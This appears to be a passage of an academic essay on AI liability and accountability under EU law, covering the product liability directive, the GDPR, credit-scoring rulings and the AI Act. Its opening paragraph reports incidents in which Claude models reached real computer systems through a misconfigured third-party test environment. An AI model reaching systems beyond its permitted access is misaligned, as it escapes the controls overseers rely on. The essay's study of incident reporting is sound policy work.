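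The incident also shows the importance of communication. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recalls that on 30 July the company had reported three other incidents, in which Claude models reached real computer systems because of a third party's misconfigured test environment. AISI had discovered its own incident two days earlier. If Anthropic knew about those three incidents in time, it had a duty to warn everyone running similar tests. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports or independently investigates such incidents. Without rules that do, the communication that Vedder and Custers recommend depends largely on goodwill.

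### Who pays under European law?

AISI found no harm, so nobody had to decide who should pay. European law now partly settles that question for cases in which AI does injure someone. Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Liability is strict under both, but the new law makes it easier in some technically complex cases to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage.

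The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In the hospital case, the firm would therefore count as a manufacturer and could be strictly liable to the man.

Under the directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so the man could claim the full amount from any one of them, such as the firm or the maker of a faulty component in its program. The company that paid could then try to recover a share from the others under national law. The victim doesn't have to wait while the companies argue over their shares, and if one of them is bankrupt, the others bear the loss. This is a strong practical argument for overlapping responsibility, and a better one than Vedder and Custers give.

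The hospital would probably not be liable under the directive, because it neither made nor sold the program. It could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the program outside the firm's control. Otherwise the man would have to rely on national law, which often requires fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. European law on AI liability therefore concentrates on designers and sellers, and leaves most claims against deployers to the member states.

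Vedder and Custers were particularly worried about limits on liability, and objected to what they describe as a Bush administration plan to restrict it to risks foreseeable at the time of design. The *New York Times* article they cite, by Robert Pear, describes a slightly different limit. The administration was arguing in court that patients could not sue over drugs and medical devices that the American regulator had approved. Both limits have the defect that worried Vedder and Custers, because they settle the manufacturer's liability before anyone knows how the product will work in ordinary use.

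Even under the new directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is much stricter than asking what the designers foresaw, because a firm cannot plead ignorance of something that experts elsewhere could have told it. Member states may, within limits, make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects.

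The new directive also changes when a defect must have been undiscoverable for the defence to apply. Under the 1985 directive, this was when the product went on the market. Now the defect must remain undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, including any time after the sale when it can still update the software. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. Suppose researchers first find a way to detect the flaw in the hospital's program a year after the sale, and the program misses a heart attack in the second year. The firm might have escaped liability under the old directive, but it could not use the defence under the new one if it still controlled the program.

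Vedder and Custers argue that responsibility should not end at the design stage, since nobody can know every drawback by then. This implies that designers should keep looking for problems and correct the ones they find. It does not imply that they should pay for a defect nobody could have found at any stage, because the scheme assigns duties by expertise and power, and nobody had the relevant expertise. A case for making the firm pay anyway would need other grounds, such as that it profits from the program and can insure itself more easily than a patient can.

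## Accountability for algorithms and the design of regulation

When a bank refuses someone a loan, she has usually suffered no harm that product liability law would compensate, but she may still want the bank to give good reasons for its decision. Giving such reasons is roughly what Vedder and Naudts mean by accountability. They wrote in 2017, the year before the GDPR began to apply, and the obvious reply is that the GDPR already makes the bank accountable.

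The GDPR gives this reply a lot of support. It requires the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data, to obey the rules and be able to show that it does. The bank must keep records of what it does with personal data and why. Before it uses a program to score loan applicants, it must assess the risks to their rights, and it must consult the data protection authority if it cannot reduce a high risk. It must also tell applicants in plain language what it is doing with their data. Applicants have a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, for instance where the applicant has explicitly consented, but even then she can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

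Vedder and Naudts want to keep the GDPR's general approach of letting organisations use data and holding them accountable for how they use it. But they argue that records, impact assessments, transparency and the right against automated decisions all work poorly when software searches large data sets for patterns.

### Where the GDPR falls short

An impact assessment takes place before the program is in use, when its effects are hard to predict. Some algorithms rely on random choices, and many systems combine the results of several algorithms. Companies also value such software because it finds new uses for data, so they may not know the software's final purpose when they assess it. The effects also depend on the setting. A credit score that works tolerably well for loans may do damage when it starts to affect someone's other opportunities. The criticism is a little overstated, because the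 GDPR requires controllers to review an assessment when the risk changes, but a review helps only if somebody notices the change.

Records have a similar weakness. An authority can learn from them what data the bank used and for what purpose, but a scoring program is meant to sort people, so the authority can't tell from different treatment alone whether the program is unfair.

The transparency rules require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Vedder and Naudts point out that this could mean the mathematics or the reasons behind the result. A bank could list the kinds of data it uses without telling the applicant which counted most. Companies also keep algorithms secret for commercial reasons. Vedder and Naudts are right to separate secrecy from complexity, because secrecy is a choice the law can overrule. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making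 based on machine learning from big data*, argues that only oversight bodies should normally have full access, since publication could expose personal data and help people game the system. This limit seems sensible, but it makes the choice of oversight body more important.

The right against automated decisions covers only decisions that are *solely* automated, so a bank might escape it by having a clerk approve each score. The clerk may be reluctant to overrule a calculation that looks objective. The right also relies largely on applicants to contest decisions, and they would have to understand a great many of them to know which to contest. If the bank bought the score from an agency, it may be unable to explain how the agency arrived at it.

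People whose data nobody collected are even worse off. Suppose an employer reads that people who live far from work tend to resign within a year, and rejects an applicant for that reason. The profile came from other people's data, and a human made the decision. Under the GDPR, controllers are accountable mainly to the data subject, the person whose data they process, backed by data protection authorities. Where there is no data subject, it is unclear who is entitled to an account, and Vedder and Naudts doubt that privacy regulators can do justice to all the other interests involved.

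### Mary, her car and her dog

Vedder illustrates such a profile in his 2018 chapter with Mary, who owns a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier. An algorithm finds that people who own both run a relatively high risk of an incurable, fatal disease. These people are a random group, meaning that an algorithm has grouped them by shared data points and they may not know they belong to it. Their high risk is a non-distributive property, because it is true of Mary only as a member of the group. Vedder says that Mary could be at high risk in this sense and also be the healthiest person in the world.

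Suppose, for example, that 3 per cent of people with both the car and the dog will get the disease, compared with 1 per cent of people generally. Suppose also that only carriers of a certain gene can get it, and that 30 per cent of carriers do. One in ten of the owners must then carry the gene, compared with one in thirty people generally. Mary doesn't carry it, so she won't get the disease. An insurer that knows about the car and the dog but not the gene will still put her risk at 3 per cent, and may charge her three times the usual price. If she sells the car, the insurer's estimate falls to 1 per cent, although her health hasn't changed. The gene, by contrast, is a distributive property, and a carrier who sold her car would still have it.

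Vedder contrasts Mary's risk as a member of the group with her prospects "in her own right", but the contrast is less sharp than he suggests. A doctor who tells Mary that she is healthy is also comparing her with a group of people of her age with similar test results. The doctor's group is better because the features that define it are related to the disease. The insurer seems to treat Mary unfairly because it charges her more on the basis of facts that have no known connection with her health and that she had no reason to think mattered. Judging her as a member of a group can't be unfair in itself, or all insurance would be unfair.

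The insurer could reply that its prices are accurate on average, and that other customers would otherwise have to cover the extra cost. European law does not always accept that defence. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck down the exception that had let insurers use accurate statistics to charge men and women different premiums. But sex was already a protected characteristic, like ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. Owning a Corsa and a terrier is not, so discrimination law gives Mary little protection unless that combination is a proxy for a protected characteristic.

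Legislators can't solve this by adding items to the list, because algorithms can create new groups much faster than parliaments can protect them. Vedder and Naudts therefore want a broader idea of "unfair differentiation", but they offer no test for distinguishing it from fair differentiation.

Vedder concedes that a group profile becomes personal data once somebody applies it to an identifiable person. The GDPR therefore covers Mary's insurer, which makes his case against data protection law narrower than the chapter's title suggests. The GDPR does not cover the next part of his story, in which Mary, who is interested in epidemiology, reads about the finding in a journal, looks at her dog and her car, and trembles. Nobody has processed her data or decided anything about her, and more transparency would not have helped, because the publication of the finding frightened her.

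Many countries give patients a right not to know about unintended results of medical tests. Vedder asks whether people like Mary should have similar protection, but he doesn't answer. Such protection seems hard to provide, because a journal's editors, unlike a doctor, cannot ask people beforehand what they want to know without revealing the news.

### Vedder's proposal and the human rights alternative

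Since nobody can foresee all the effects of an algorithm, Vedder and Naudts want those who use it to assess its effects beforehand and account for them afterwards. They suggest monitoring industries that rely heavily on algorithms, finding the settings where particular risks have become tangible, and establishing authorities for those settings. In 2018 Vedder added that duties to keep records, assess impacts and report to an authority should apply even where no personal data are involved. He wanted the authority to include companies and NGOs, as well as ethicists and lawyers who would help put moral and legal problems into words.

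Much of this is vague, and Vedder and Naudts admit that they offer only "rudimentary contours" of an answer. They don't explain whether the authority could ban a program or only criticise it, or what would happen when its corporate members disagreed with its NGOs. Ethicists may well notice problems that engineers miss, but they disagree with one another and are unelected. Their role is easiest to defend if they identify problems and leave the decisions to people who answer to the public.

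The later paper *Principle-based recommendations for big data and machine learning in food safety* (Sapienza and Vedder, 2021) uses ethical principles to give practical advice. Its P-SAFETY model adapts principles from official documents on AI to food risk assessment. The core principles are safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and transparency, with privacy and data protection as a "meta-principle". researchportal.be dates the paper to 2023 and names only Vedder, but Salvatore Sapienza is its first author.

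The European Food Safety Authority, for instance, uses surveys in which people list everything they ate and drank over the previous 24 hours. Their answers can reveal that they are fasting for Ramadan, and so probably their religion, even if the survey never asked about it. Sapienza and Vedder use the general principle of privacy to give a specific warning about what analysts can infer from a diet. But they do not draft technical rules, because they think nobody has a proven method for turning principles into practice. They call their recommendations broad normative statements, so a regulator would still have to write the technical rules.

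McGregor, Murray and Ng (2019) argue in *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability* that debates about algorithms use words such as "bias" and "unfairness" too loosely, and that human rights law already supplies an agreed account of harm and established tests for when somebody has violated a right. It also requires remedies for victims. They suggest letting people bring a claim when they suspect, but cannot prove, that an algorithm has harmed them, which would help members of random groups.

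McGregor and colleagues' argument about group predictions takes Vedder's worry further. Human rights law forbids arbitrary interference with a person's rights, so a decision to interfere must rest on reasons specific to that person. But a statistical model predicts how similar people tend to behave. McGregor and colleagues conclude that an algorithm alone must never decide a question of sentencing, bail or parole. They discuss Eric Loomis's case, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a commercial program's estimate of the risk of reoffending as long as it did not determine the sentence. Loomis could not find out how the program weighted its factors. They therefore doubt that a human decision-maker is much of a safeguard unless that person understands the program and is willing to overrule it.

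For prisons and courts, this is a better guide than anything in Vedder's texts. It helps Mary less, because the insurer can arbitrarily interfere with a right only if she has one, and there is no obvious human right to an ordinary insurance premium. Human rights law also binds states directly but, as McGregor and colleagues acknowledge, creates only "expectations" for businesses. They do improve on Vedder and Naudts in their treatment of unpredictability. Vedder and Naudts see it mainly as an obstacle to accountability, while McGregor and colleagues argue that an organisation that knowingly uses an unpredictable algorithm should bear more responsibility for the results.

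### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU Court of Justice has since answered some of these complaints by interpreting the GDPR more broadly than Vedder and Naudts expected. In the first case, SCHUFA (C-634/21), a lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but not how it weighted the data. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

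In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, nobody could give the woman a proper explanation, since SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling largely addresses the complaint about chains of algorithms where the later decision depends heavily on the earlier result, but not where a score is one consideration among several. It also makes it harder to escape the rules by having a clerk approve the score.

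In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because she failed an automated credit check. The Court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step. Telling the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

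This answers Vedder and Naudts' question about what "the logic involved" means, and it overrides some corporate secrecy, much as de Laat recommends. It could even make random groups visible. If Mary's insurer set her premium automatically and refused her the normal price, it might have to tell her that she would have paid a third as much without the Corsa. She would then know what group she was in, but she still could not show that the price was unlawful, which supports Vedder's view that transparency is only a beginning.

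### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is closer to what Vedder and Naudts proposed. It covers AI whether or not personal data are involved, and places its heaviest duties on uses legislators consider high-risk. Those listed in Annex III include credit scoring, recruitment, life and health insurance pricing, and emergency patient triage. This resembles their suggestion to find the settings where risks have become tangible, although nothing indicates that legislators took it from them.

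Under the Act, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They have to identify the groups of people it is likely to affect, plan what to do if something goes wrong, and report the results to an authority. The hospital in the invented case would have to do this if it provides a public service, and so would Mary's insurer. The duty addresses Vedder's complaint that the law neglects groups, and partly meets his demand for reporting beyond personal data. But it does not apply to most private employers, and it still requires people to predict a system's effects.

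The assessments are not yet compulsory. The rules for uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The July 2026 amendment, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets organisations reuse parts of a GDPR impact assessment. That saves work but may encourage them to look only for the privacy problems they have already found.

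For accountability after the event, the *EU AI Act* requires companies that supply high-risk systems to monitor them in use and report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights law. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation if an organisation relied on a high-risk system listed in Annex III for a decision that seriously affected them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one also covers decisions that a human makes with a machine's help. The man in the hospital case could therefore ask why he had to wait, even though a nurse could have overruled the ranking.

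The right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone it. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so until then an organisation might argue that the right covers nothing.

The Act's advisory forum looks most like the broadly composed authority that Vedder wanted. The Act's governance rules have applied since August 2025, but the forum did not meet until 19 June 2026. It has five permanent members, including the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, and 174 others whom the Commission chose from industry, civil society and academia, as FRA (2026) reports. However, it only advises the Commission and the board of national representatives that oversees the Act. Nobody has to justify an algorithm to it, so it isn't a forum in Vedder and Naudts' sense.

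Its creation also shows that a body needs more than a varied membership to be legitimate. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, civil society groups and researchers complained that, seven months after applications closed, they still had no results and too little information about the selection. A body meant to improve accountability should at least explain how it chose its members.

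National equality bodies may be more useful to people like Mary's fellow owners. The 2026 amendment lets them obtain an AI system's documentation through the authority that supervises it, so they can examine systems that privacy regulators might misjudge. But they can use this power only within their legal mandates, which mostly follow the existing lists of protected characteristics.

Cost is a serious objection to going further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are already excessive and that the amendment only gave more time to meet them. The EU, in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), concedes that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, but blames late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. That explanation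 suggests poor preparation more than a mistake in the rules.

Even so, Vedder's reporting duties would be harder to administer than the AI Act, because he thinks data about things other than people can also affect people in questionable ways. Vedder and Naudts give seeds, medicines and the weather as examples. If everyone who analyses such data had to report to an authority, it would receive more reports than it could handle. A better rule would require a report only when an organisation uses a group profile to decide what people pay or whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. This rule would cover Mary's insurer but not the epidemiologists.
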